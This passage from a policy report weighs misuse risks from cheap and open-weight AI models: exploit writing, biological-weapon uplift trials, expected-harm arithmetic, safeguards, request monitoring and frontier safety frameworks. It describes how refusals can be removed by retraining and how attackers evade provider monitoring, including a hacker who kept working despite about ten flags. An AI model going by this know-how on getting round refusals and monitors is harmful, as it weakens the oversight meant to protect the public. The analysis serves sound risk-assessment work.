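There is much less evidence from real attacks than from tests. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, published soon after GLM-5.2 came out, reports that people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get the model to help with hacking. But Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint told Axios that many of the AI-generated exploits and malware seen in real use weren't very good. He thought criminals wanted to use AI at scale but mostly lacked the skill.

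Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made a similar point about GLM-5.3. As Blanco reports, Lambert noted in early October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, more than a month after Z.AI released the weights. He thinks this weakens the argument for banning open models.

The lack of known cases is a reasonable objection to predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence about whether attackers are using the model. Investigators would find it hard to identify a model that ran on an attacker's own servers, because no company would have a record of the prompts. Many victims also take much longer than a month to discover and report an intrusion. The tests show what an attacker could do with some preparation, and the lack of known cases suggests that either the preparation or the remaining steps are harder than the $1,000 figure implies.

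### Whether defenders can get there first

Defenders can run the same searches as attackers, with some advantages. They can start before a new model is public, and one fix can protect every user. They can also stop once they have repaired a flaw, while an attacker who finds one still has to write the exploit.

Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. The capability lag gives defenders a few months for this work before attackers can download a similar model.

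But finding more flaws creates more work for the people who maintain software. Ben Asher and colleagues, who sent Mozilla 112 reports from one project, describe maintainers as overwhelmed. Someone had to read each of those reports and decide what to do. A company can hire more staff, but a volunteer who maintains a small, widely used program may not be able to keep up.

Attackers can also use every public fix to see where to look for the flaw. In the Firefox study, the median fix was public for 19 days before it reached users in a new release. Mythos Preview needed less than an hour for its first exploit. Weekly releases shorten the wait, but a fix that becomes public just after one release could still take nearly seven days to reach users. An attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours to write an exploit, as GLM-5.3 did, would then have five or six days to use it, plus the time people take to restart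 their browsers.

Windows has a similar delay. Microsoft's automatic update service, which Xiao and colleagues consider relatively fast, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of a company's enrolled devices. It doesn't force a restart until day 11.

To shorten the wait, Ament and colleagues suggest that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and release them sooner. They also advise against fixing several flaws at once if an attacker could combine them. Secrecy is harder for open-source projects, which develop their code in public. It may also become less useful for other software, because Mythos Preview could work out the Windows flaws without seeing the source code.

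The developer at jyn.dev agrees that models can find and fix flaws quickly and that getting the fixes onto people's machines is the hard part. Firefox is close to the best case, since it downloads updates automatically and needs only a restart. Medical devices and industrial control systems often have fixed maintenance windows, and their owners may not be able to shut them down at short notice. If a hospital can update a machine only every six months, a $1,000 exploit could stay useful against it for most of that time.

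## Judging help with biological and chemical weapons

Help with a biological weapon is the standard example of a single-query harm because people fear that one good answer could give a lone attacker the expertise they lack. A pathogen that spreads from person to person could then do enormous damage with no further help from the model. But a novice would probably need good advice for months, and would also have to obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work and release the result without being stopped.

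### What the advice costs

The best evidence on cost comes from a laboratory trial run by Active Site, a nonprofit that studies AI and biology. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), gave 77 people with little laboratory experience access to leading models for eight weeks. The heaviest user used 1.4 million tokens, which would cost $14 at Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices even if all of them were output tokens. A hundred times as many would cost $1,400.

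The trial cost $1.9 million, according to a post by one of its authors for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. That is about $12,400 for each of the 153 participants, half of whom had no access to models. A careful experiment has costs that an attacker wouldn't have, but tokens were clearly a tiny part of the expense. If token prices rose tenfold, the heaviest user would pay $140, which wouldn't deter anyone prepared to spend months on a weapon.

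An assessor can therefore fill in the worksheet's inference line in a minute. The difficult entries are the chance that the advice is good enough and the chance that the person can act on it.

### Why one answer isn't enough

Suppose a project depends on 20 decisions (an invented number) and a novice follows a model's advice on all of them. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the chance of getting every decision right is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With a model that is right 98% of the time, it is about 67%. Both models would look impressive on a single question, but the second would be far more useful over the whole project.

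This assumes that the novice never catches a mistake. An expert would catch many, but novices are poor judges of the answers they get. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had people with little experience of biology answer difficult questions with the help of several models. When participants said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time. Laboratory work exposes some of these errors, but it takes time and money.

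The label "single-query" fits in the sense that asking for more answers doesn't make the pathogen more harmful. But testing a model one question at a time can miss errors that would ruin a real project.

### Early studies of written plans

In the first studies, participants planned an attack on paper. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) compared groups that had both a language model and the internet with groups that had only the internet. RAND, which published the study, summarised the result as no measurable change in the risk of an attack.

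OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a similar comparison involving 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and too small to be conclusive.

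Walsh (2024) argued that both studies had too many limitations to settle the question and were more useful as guides to better research. The studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models they tested are several generations old.

In 2025, Anthropic got a different result in what it calls a bioweapons acquisition uplift trial. According to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company measured how much a model without its usual restrictions helped novices, compared with Google search and earlier models. Biosecurity experts graded the novices' work. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME that Claude Opus 4 performed significantly better than both alternatives.

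Anthropic released the model with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic describes this as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop such weapons. The decision doesn't prove that the model would have helped them succeed, since the trial graded plans that nobody had to carry out.

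### The same models at a desk and in a laboratory

Two studies published in February 2026 most clearly show the difference between answering questions and doing the work. They tested largely the same models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain why the results differed so much.

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of computer-based tasks, the longest allowing up to 13 hours. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with models and working with only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each under one of the two conditions.

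Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4, which is still a large effect.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without. Experts who had the internet but no AI scored 22%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. But these novices often did worse than a model working alone. On a test of molecular biology, they scored 25%, while the best model alone scored 49%.

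The models made no clear difference on one task, a virology design problem for which everyone received the key scientific paper. Novices scored 53% with models and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the hard part was finding the right information, which the paper already contained. If so, an assessor should compare the model with everything a determined attacker could find without it, since a comparison group with less information makes the uplift look larger.

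Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 novices to use models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to choose suitable materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models' safety filters were off.

The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in ordinary research. Four people with access to models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five people without access (6.6%).

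The models may still have helped. People who had them were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without them. When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So the models might have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it.

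The trial was also too small for tasks this difficult. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet-only group to finish. At the actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so its finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that there was none. But even the top of the range is below the ratio of 3.4 from the computer-based study, so the two results probably reflect a real gap between written tests and laboratory work.

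Several things could contribute to that gap. Experts write the test questions using the right technical terms, while a novice in a laboratory has to work out what to ask. Unlike someone taking a test, the novice also has to carry out the work after getting an answer, and one mistake can ruin several days of it. Some participants also didn't make full use of the models. Forty percent never uploaded a picture, though that may be the easiest way to show what has gone wrong.

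### Whether hands-on skill still protects us

Many biologists would give the simpler explanation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and usually learned through practice. On this view, better advice has limited value because novices mainly lack practical skill and materials.

The trial offers some support for this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it. A real attacker would also have to obtain a laboratory and materials, which Active Site supplied, and combine the tasks into one project, which participants didn't have to do.

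However, a later analysis of the participants' conversations suggests that bad advice was a large part of the problem. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, with colleagues from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation) examined the DNA task. Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials. The original study counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but only 12 succeeded, so most people seemed to have failed at the lab work itself.

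But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials. The laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 people used a workable combination and method in their last attempt. The other 31 couldn't have succeeded, however skilful they were. Of the 29, 41% succeeded, about twice the 21% that the original count implies.

If the models had given all 60 people a workable plan and the same 41% had then succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better at laboratory work. It also covers only one of the three core tasks. Still, a model could choose the materials entirely on a computer, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make the mistakes they found. They also found that the older models did much worse on badly written questions, which novices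 tend to ask.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists argue that people use "tacit knowledge" for skills that differ greatly in difficulty. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose an undocumented problem takes years. The scientists believe that the simplest route to misuse requires only the basic skills.

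The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow cells, which the designers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, so skills that are easy to learn separately may be much harder to combine. The trial's eight weeks of half-days is also near the short end of Jia and colleagues' timescale, and a determined attacker could practise for longer.

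Automation might eventually reduce the need for manual skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biology agents, reports that a model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot, and that all three real experiments worked after the model corrected errors in its code. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a more ambitious system in Shanghai in which agents plan experiments from ordinary written requests and run the equipment.

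Turner points out that people still built that laboratory, stocked it and dealt with some equipment failures. Its demonstrations didn't involve cells or animals, and the researchers didn't test whether a novice could use it for dangerous work. For now, such a system seems to shift the need for skill from the person making the request to the people who run the laboratory, who may ask what the request is for.

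Bad advice caused so many of the failures that the case for hands-on skill as the main bottleneck is weaker than it looked when the trial results came out. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, even though they had all the materials they needed. Better advice probably raises the chance of success by more than the 2026 headline result suggests, but still leaves it low for a novice working alone.

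### What open models know

An attacker can get expert-level answers to written questions from models that anyone can download. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 open-weight models, including the company's own new model, Beam, on four written tests.

| Written test | Expert reference score | Best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
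| Advanced research problems | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% (Beam) |

All 13 models beat the expert reference on the pathogen test, scoring at least 48.3%. One of them, Meta's Muse Glimmer, runs on a home computer. An attacker seeking written knowledge of this kind no longer has to wait for better open models or rent a large one.

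In Zhang and colleagues' study, the closed models of mid-2025 averaged 41% on a version of the same pathogen test. The questions may have changed since then, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But people can probably now download models that have more of this knowledge than the ones Active Site's participants used.

High scores on biology benchmarks are less informative than they used to be. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) conclude that many biology questions no longer help distinguish what newer models can do. Recent gains are mostly on difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks.

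Refusals provide little protection. Muse Glimmer refused 77% of a set of high-risk requests, Beam 65% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 61%, but none of the other ten models refused more than 36%. Retraining can lower even the higher rates.

Reflection AI also ran a small trial with late-2026 models. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for making a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Experts helped design the scoring. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. One person using Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's combined total.

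Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the trial can't show that because nobody in it worked without AI. It is slightly better evidence for the narrower claim that releasing Beam adds little to what Kimi K3 already offers, although the difference between the groups wasn't statistically significant. An assessor should be more interested in the person who scored 56 than in the typical score of zero, which is reassuring about typical novices. The company is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models, and those trials should be more useful.

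There is much less evidence on chemical weapons than on biological weapons. Reflection AI reports only a multiple-choice test, on which the open models scored between 59% and 78%. Guessing would score 25%, and there is no expert score for comparison. The test measures background knowledge and leaves out the most sensitive information. An assessor can't assume the biology results apply to chemical weapons, because the skills, materials and possible harm are different. A chemical doesn't reproduce or spread from one victim to the next, so the damage depends on how much the attacker can make and deliver.

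### Applying the three tests

Multiplying the inference budget by ten would barely change the expected harm. In Active Site's trial, participants who used more tokens per session were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Some may have used more because they were struggling, so extra use may still have helped. The heaviest user's inference cost at most $14.

A better model could significantly help an attacker if it avoided the kind of mistakes that ruined many attempts at the DNA task, though how much would depend on the attacker. Someone with laboratory training might need advice on only a few difficult points and would be better at spotting errors. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases of worrying biological research that Anthropic found among its users in September, and the people involved were scientists.

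Trials with novices may miss the attackers who would gain most in absolute terms. METR's post notes that trials with expert teams would be harder to run, because it is difficult to recruit experts and to define success at new research. Until such trials exist, an assessor should fill in one worksheet for a novice and another for a trained biologist, with a wider range for the biologist.

### A small chance of a very large harm

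The expected harm depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an outbreak would do $1 trillion of damage, and that an attacker has a 25% chance of getting usable advice without AI and a 50% chance with it. An attacker who gets the advice then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of completing every other step. The expected harm of one attempt is $25 million without AI and $50 million with it.

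AI therefore adds $25 million in expected harm per attempt, even though the attempt will almost certainly fail. The next table varies only the chance of completing the remaining steps. It also shows how many attempts a year it would take for the harm added by AI to equal the $893 million in AI-related losses in the FBI's report for 2025.

| Chance that the remaining steps succeed | Expected harm added by AI per attempt | Attempts a year to match AI-related fraud |
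|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $250 million | about 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $25 million | about 36 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $2.5 million | about 360 |
| 1 in 1 million | $250,000 | about 3,600 |

If the top row is right, a handful of attackers would matter more than all the reported AI-related fraud, while under the bottom row the risk would be minor unless thousands of people tried. Assessors can't determine by experiment which row is right, because researchers would have to watch about 30,000 attempts without a success to show with 95% confidence that the chance of success is below 1 in 10,000.

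Expert judgement varies almost as widely. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including biosecurity experts, virologists and forecasters with good track records. They asked for the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or by attack, that killed at least 100,000 or did at least $1 trillion of damage. The median answer was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. For $1 trillion of damage, those probabilities imply expected harm of $50 million to $10 billion for the year.

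After the forecasters learned the results of Active Site's trial, their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak fell to 0.2%. They had expected 27% of the people with models to complete the core tasks, more than five times the actual figure. When Parry and colleagues asked about an imaginary repeat of the trial in which 25% succeeded with newer models and 5% without, the median rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. The extra 0.4 percentage points would add $4 billion a year in expected harm, more than four times the AI-related fraud losses.

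These forecasts are a poor basis for a precise estimate because nobody can check them against a long record of similar outbreaks, but they do suggest that new trial results should change an assessment. METR's post proposes running such trials about every six months, because four new leading models came out while Active Site's trial was under way.

A sceptic could object that multiplying a guess by a trillion dollars can justify almost any precaution. One answer is to work out how likely success would have to be for a particular precaution to be worth its cost:

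break-even chance = yearly cost ÷ (attempts per year × reduction in the chance of usable advice × harm of the event)

Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and brings an attacker's chance of getting usable advice back down from 50% to 25%. If there are ten attempts a year and an outbreak would do $1 trillion of damage, the safeguard is worth its cost when an attacker with usable advice has more than a 1 in 125,000 chance of completing the remaining steps. For a chemical attack that would do $1 billion of damage, that chance would have to be above 1 in 125. People who can't agree on the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above or below those figures. But if attackers can download an equally good open model, the safeguard doesn't reduce their chance of getting usable advice, so it isn't worth its cost at any probability.

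## Choosing safeguards that fit the pathway

A safeguard works only if it acts on a step that the attacker can't avoid. Refusals in a closed model don't stop someone who can download an equally good open one. A bank that delays suspicious transfers hinders every fraudster who needs a transfer, whichever model wrote the messages.

The table matches ten safeguards to the pathways they suit best. Anderljung and Hazell listed many of the safeguards in 2023. The entries are judgements based on the evidence above.

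| Safeguard | Where it fits best | Effect of cheap inference | Effect of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifiers that judge single answers | Weapons advice and exploit writing | Attackers can afford more attempts | Attackers can remove trained refusals, and the provider's classifiers don't come with the download |
| Rate limits and account bans | Mass posting, phishing, long scam conversations | A spending cap allows more output each year, but a token cap doesn't | They reach only customers of a company that hosts the model |
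| Customer checks by cloud providers | Very large jobs, such as analysing a country's video | Jobs shrink until they look like ordinary use | They cover rented chips but not chips the attacker owns |
| Chip export controls | State projects that need thousands of chips | More efficient models need fewer chips | Anyone can copy the weights, so chips are the main thing left to control |
| Training-compute thresholds | New abilities at the largest developers | Smaller models can partly catch up by reasoning for longer | Duties fall on the developer and don't reach later copies |
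| Staged or withheld release | Exploit writing, where defenders can act quickly | Rivals can afford to reproduce the ability sooner | Another developer's open release ends the protection |
| Platform moderation | Influence operations | Fake accounts can vary their text more, and moderators can check more of it | Little direct effect |
| Payment controls | Fraud | More victims reach the payment stage | Little direct effect |
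| DNA-order screening | Biological weapons | Almost none | Little direct effect |
| Faster patching | Exploits and intrusions | Attackers and defenders both find flaws faster | Patching becomes more urgent |

### Defences outside the model

Platforms, banks and DNA suppliers see their part of an attack no matter who runs the model, and their defences can cost the attacker much more than they cost the defender. Anderljung and Hazell mention that social networks could ask for identification or charge a small subscription for each account. At a dollar a month, the Brexit botnet's 13,000 accounts would cost $13,000 a month, a hundred times the highest estimate for writing all its posts with Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the fee would also drive away some real users. Anderljung and Hazell call this the misuse-use tradeoff and warn that some restrictions reduce legitimate use more than misuse.

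In DNA-order screening, companies that make DNA to order check each request for dangerous sequences and check who is ordering. In the invented bioweapon example, a model raised the expected harm of one attempt from $25 million to $50 million. If screening halved the attacker's chance of completing the remaining steps, the figure would fall back to $25 million, even if the attacker had the best model available. The real effect would depend on how many suppliers take part. Chemical weapons policy already takes a similar approach. Anderljung and Hazell point out that much of the export-control system around the Chemical Weapons Convention restricts chemicals and their ingredients rather than information about them.

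Puri also favours protecting the materials and data that attacks need, but warns that the critical weak points are hard to find and that the work needs funding and coordination across many industries.

### How many requests a provider can catch

A company that serves a model has a chance to notice misuse each time a customer sends a request. If it catches each harmful request with the same probability, independently of the others, then:

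chance of going unnoticed = (1 − chance of being caught per request)^requests

| Harmful requests | Unnoticed if the company catches 1% | Unnoticed if it catches 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 37% |
| 10,000 | practically zero | 0.005% |

A company that catches 1% of harmful requests is almost sure to catch someone who sends thousands of them, but a person who needs only five good answers will probably get them unnoticed. To have even a 50% chance of catching that person, the company would have to catch about 13% of harmful requests.

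Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a case close to the 1% rate. A hacker used two closed models to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one policy violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine. The formula makes at least one flag almost certain, and the hacker triggered about ten, but the attacks continued. The percentage in the formula must therefore be the chance that the company notices a request and acts on it effectively. If only one flag in ten led to a permanent ban, the right-hand column would apply.

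The company can't simply act on every flag. Suppose it handles 100 million requests a day and one in a million is harmful. If its filter catches 1% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will get about 100,000 false alarms a day and one correct flag.

High volume also makes attackers easier to detect, because the company can compare accounts instead of single requests. After 1,000 requests, an ordinary customer would have about one false alarm, while an attacker would have about ten flags. The chance of an ordinary customer getting ten or more is roughly one in nine million. After only five requests, however, a single flag is still far more likely to come from an ordinary customer than from an attacker.

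The formula probably overstates detection, because one attacker's requests tend to resemble each other, so a filter that misses the first may miss the rest. It also assumes the company can tell which requests come from the same person.

A request that nobody notices at the time can still help investigators later. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that providers make it possible to trace text back to its source when police have a warrant. This would help police investigate someone who sent five requests as well as someone who sent thousands, and might deter both.

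These safeguards work only when the company can see the requests. If attackers run a model on their own machines, the company can't catch any requests, however many they make. Good monitoring can even encourage attackers to switch to such a model. If each caught request cost a fraudster $7, Musser's average for propagandists, catching 1% of a million messages would cost the fraudster $70,000. The fraudster in the earlier example made only $5,500, so they would have to stop or find an open model.

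Social networks, banks and other outside services may also detect misuse, and the same formula applies to them. A social network has thousands of chances to detect a botnet with thousands of accounts, but very few to detect a single forged recording.

### The remaining case for compute limits

Limits on computing power may help against some harms and not others, so an assessor has to work out which harms need a lot of it. Puri, who is mostly critical of such limits, concedes that they would help against mass surveillance and swarms of automated drones, where scale directly makes the harm worse. But Puri also argues that scale doesn't always translate into impact, since a modest number of posts matched the Brexit botnet and designing a deadly pathogen might take very little computing power.

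Reading a population's messages is a useful test case. The estimate below is calculated from assumed figures, not taken from a published source. Suppose that each of 100 million people sends 40 messages a day, at 20 tokens per message. If the model reads each person's messages for the day in one batch, along with 200 tokens of instructions, it reads 1,000 tokens per person, or 100 billion tokens a day. It then writes a 10-token verdict on each person.

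At Kimi K3.1 Pro's prices, this would cost about $210,000 a day, or $77 million a year. At the December 2024 price of the small model Phi 4, it would cost about $4.4 million a year. Most governments could afford either. If Kimi also wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning about each person, the cost would rise to about $1.2 million a day.

The job also needs little hardware. A model with 30 billion parameters does about 60 billion operations per token, so the job takes roughly 6 × 10²¹ operations a day. A chip like Nvidia's H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak. If each chip averages 40% of that, 175 are enough. That is less than a third of the roughly 570 chips that would reach the limit in the November rule on remote access. The same job for a country of 1.4 billion people would take about 2,400 chips.

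Video takes far more computation. If a million cameras each send one picture a second and the model uses 250 tokens per picture, it must process 21.6 trillion tokens a day. The same calculation gives about 37,500 chips, or 65 times the limit. Export controls could slow a project of that size. But a government could skip pictures in which nothing changes, or use specialised face-recognition software, which needs much less computation. And if better algorithms cut the computation needed by two-thirds each year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimated, the job would fit under the limit in just under four years.

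Surveillance therefore comes closer than any of the four kinds of misuse already discussed to being limited by how much inference a government can run, though this is largely no longer a limit for text. The government also needs access to the messages and enough police to act on the results. If a model monitored 100 million people and wrongly flagged one in 1,000 each day, the police would have 100,000 innocent people to investigate daily.

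*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, argues that chip controls are far from a sufficient defence because China and other authoritarian governments already use AI for surveillance, partly with open models. This is good evidence that the controls haven't prevented surveillance, but they might still have reduced it.

Drone swarms are a weaker example than Puri's concession suggests. A swarm needs more computing power as it grows, but each drone can carry its own small processor. Puri's estimate for recognising objects during four hours of autonomous driving works out at 0.7 to 7 trillion operations a second, roughly what a recent phone chip can manage. If a drone needs similar computing power, controls on data-centre chips would do little, unless the swarm depends on a large model running elsewhere. Controls on the drones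 and explosives seem more promising.

Compute limits can also delay the spread of a new ability while it is still expensive. For example, most criminals in 2026 couldn't afford the $100,000 search that weakened HAWK. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, describe a "critical period" between when a large developer discovers a dangerous ability and when many smaller groups can reproduce it. They think governments may sometimes want to lengthen this period by limiting irresponsible actors' access to computing power.

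The period can be short, however. Heim and Pilz note that training an image classifier to a given accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They add that some specialised biology models may be dangerous without needing much computing power.

### Models below the legal threshold

Training-compute thresholds have a different weakness, which is that they don't count the compute a model uses for inference. A model can reason for longer, choose the best of several answers or, as an agent, call itself hundreds of times during one task.

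Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model. DeepSeek trained it with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the EU's threshold, but it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. Caparelli Piochi adds that a model that reasons at length can outperform one fourteen times larger at standard settings.

By Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations might need only about 4.5 times the usual inference to perform like one trained with 10²⁵. Its training is 0.46 orders of magnitude short, and each order of magnitude of extra inference makes up for 0.7, so it needs 0.65 orders of magnitude more inference. To perform like a model at the 10²⁶ threshold in the US executive order, which has since been revoked, it would need about 120 times the usual inference. These figures may be too low, because the rule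 gives an upper range for the benefit of extra inference.

The EU threshold may also cover too many models. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, assumed its duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they cite estimates that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They suggest raising the threshold, letting companies contest it or adding measures of capability.

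Caparelli Piochi proposes that companies declare the most reasoning a customer can buy per request and run dangerous-capability tests at that maximum. For high-risk uses, they would also keep records of the model's reasoning. Testing at the maximum would keep companies from testing a model with too little reasoning. The EU code already includes advice to consider the computing resources available for inference, but its safety chapter covers only models that the law classes as a systemic risk. Models below that threshold can escape the advice unless regulators include them some other way.

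With open weights, users decide how much inference to run, so the developer can't set a maximum. Caparelli Piochi suggests that developers instead publish the information alongside the model. That would help an assessor decide what to test, but it wouldn't restrain an attacker.

### How current frameworks sort the harms

AI companies publish frameworks that say which dangers they test for before release. These frameworks differ most in how they treat manipulation.

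OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) closely tracks an ability only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Persuasion was a tracked category until this version. OpenAI said persuasion risks didn't fit the criteria and that many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. It kept its ban on using its products for political manipulation and continued to investigate influence operations.

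Fortune (2025) reports that experts were split over the wider changes to the framework. Some praised the clearer risk categories, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, had concerns. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz criticised OpenAI for downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

The decision makes some sense for a botnet, whose bottleneck is delivery, because a pre-release test of a model's persuasiveness is weak evidence of how many people its posts will reach. The decision makes less sense for long conversations, where better models have become more persuasive.

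The 2025 criteria partly account for scale. The test for a new risk is whether someone could already do the same harm at that scale or cost. A model also reaches the "High" level for cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. But harms that build up slowly through many small losses are unlikely to meet the severity standard. The FBI counted $893 million in AI-related fraud for 2025, which is less than 1% of $100 billion.

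In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own. The current version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), still calls harmful manipulation exploratory. The category covers models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations over the course of their interactions with the model. This description fits a persuasive chatbot better than a botnet, because people who read a botnet's posts never interact with the model.

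Google recommends the same level of protection against theft of a model's weights for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, but for different reasons. For weapons, it cites the difficulty of building defences against some of them. For cyberattacks, it expects automated defences to help, and for manipulation, it expects the harm to develop more slowly and society to be able to respond. These factors are also useful to an assessor choosing safeguards, because moderators have time to act on a slow harm but not on a forged recording released two days before an election.

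The EU code covers both cases most clearly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that companies must always assess under the code: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. According to EPD, a European organisation that supports democracy, the code's definition of manipulation includes targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers" (EPD, 2025). This wording fits both a mass campaign and a fake call to one official.

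OpenAI began covering manipulation again in May 2026, when it published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties in California and the EU. The framework sets out three tiers of risk for cyberattacks and for weapons, but none for manipulation. OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained its basis for handling the most serious risks.

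Monitoring after release fits what is known about influence operations, as long as the operators use OpenAI's models.

The new framework also has a much lower threshold for severe harm, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Fraud could still be missed, because few people would call a million thefts of $1,000 each a single incident, even though they add up to $1 billion. An assessor who deals with fraud can't rely on either OpenAI framework to list it.

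The later revisions in 2026 were mainly about cyberattacks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its Preparedness Framework because a model called Astra was close to the framework's "Critical" level. OpenAI announced more monitoring and tighter security for its research in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level, which means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

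Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% computing overhead. That is expensive at a large company, but monitoring a given amount of use should cost less as inference gets cheaper.

The frameworks also allow weaker protection when a comparable model is already available elsewhere. OpenAI may relax a safeguard if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without one, but only if relaxing it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. Google considers whether other public models have similar abilities and weaker safeguards. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* shows that the EU code exempts a model from the duty to protect its weights if people can download a more capable one.

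This makes sense for each company, because guarding an ability that anyone can download achieves little. But open models are three to ten months behind, so the EU's duty to protect a particular model's weights could end within a year of its release. Because the exemption compares overall capabilities, an assessor should check that the open model is also better at the dangerous task.

### What a two-week delay buys

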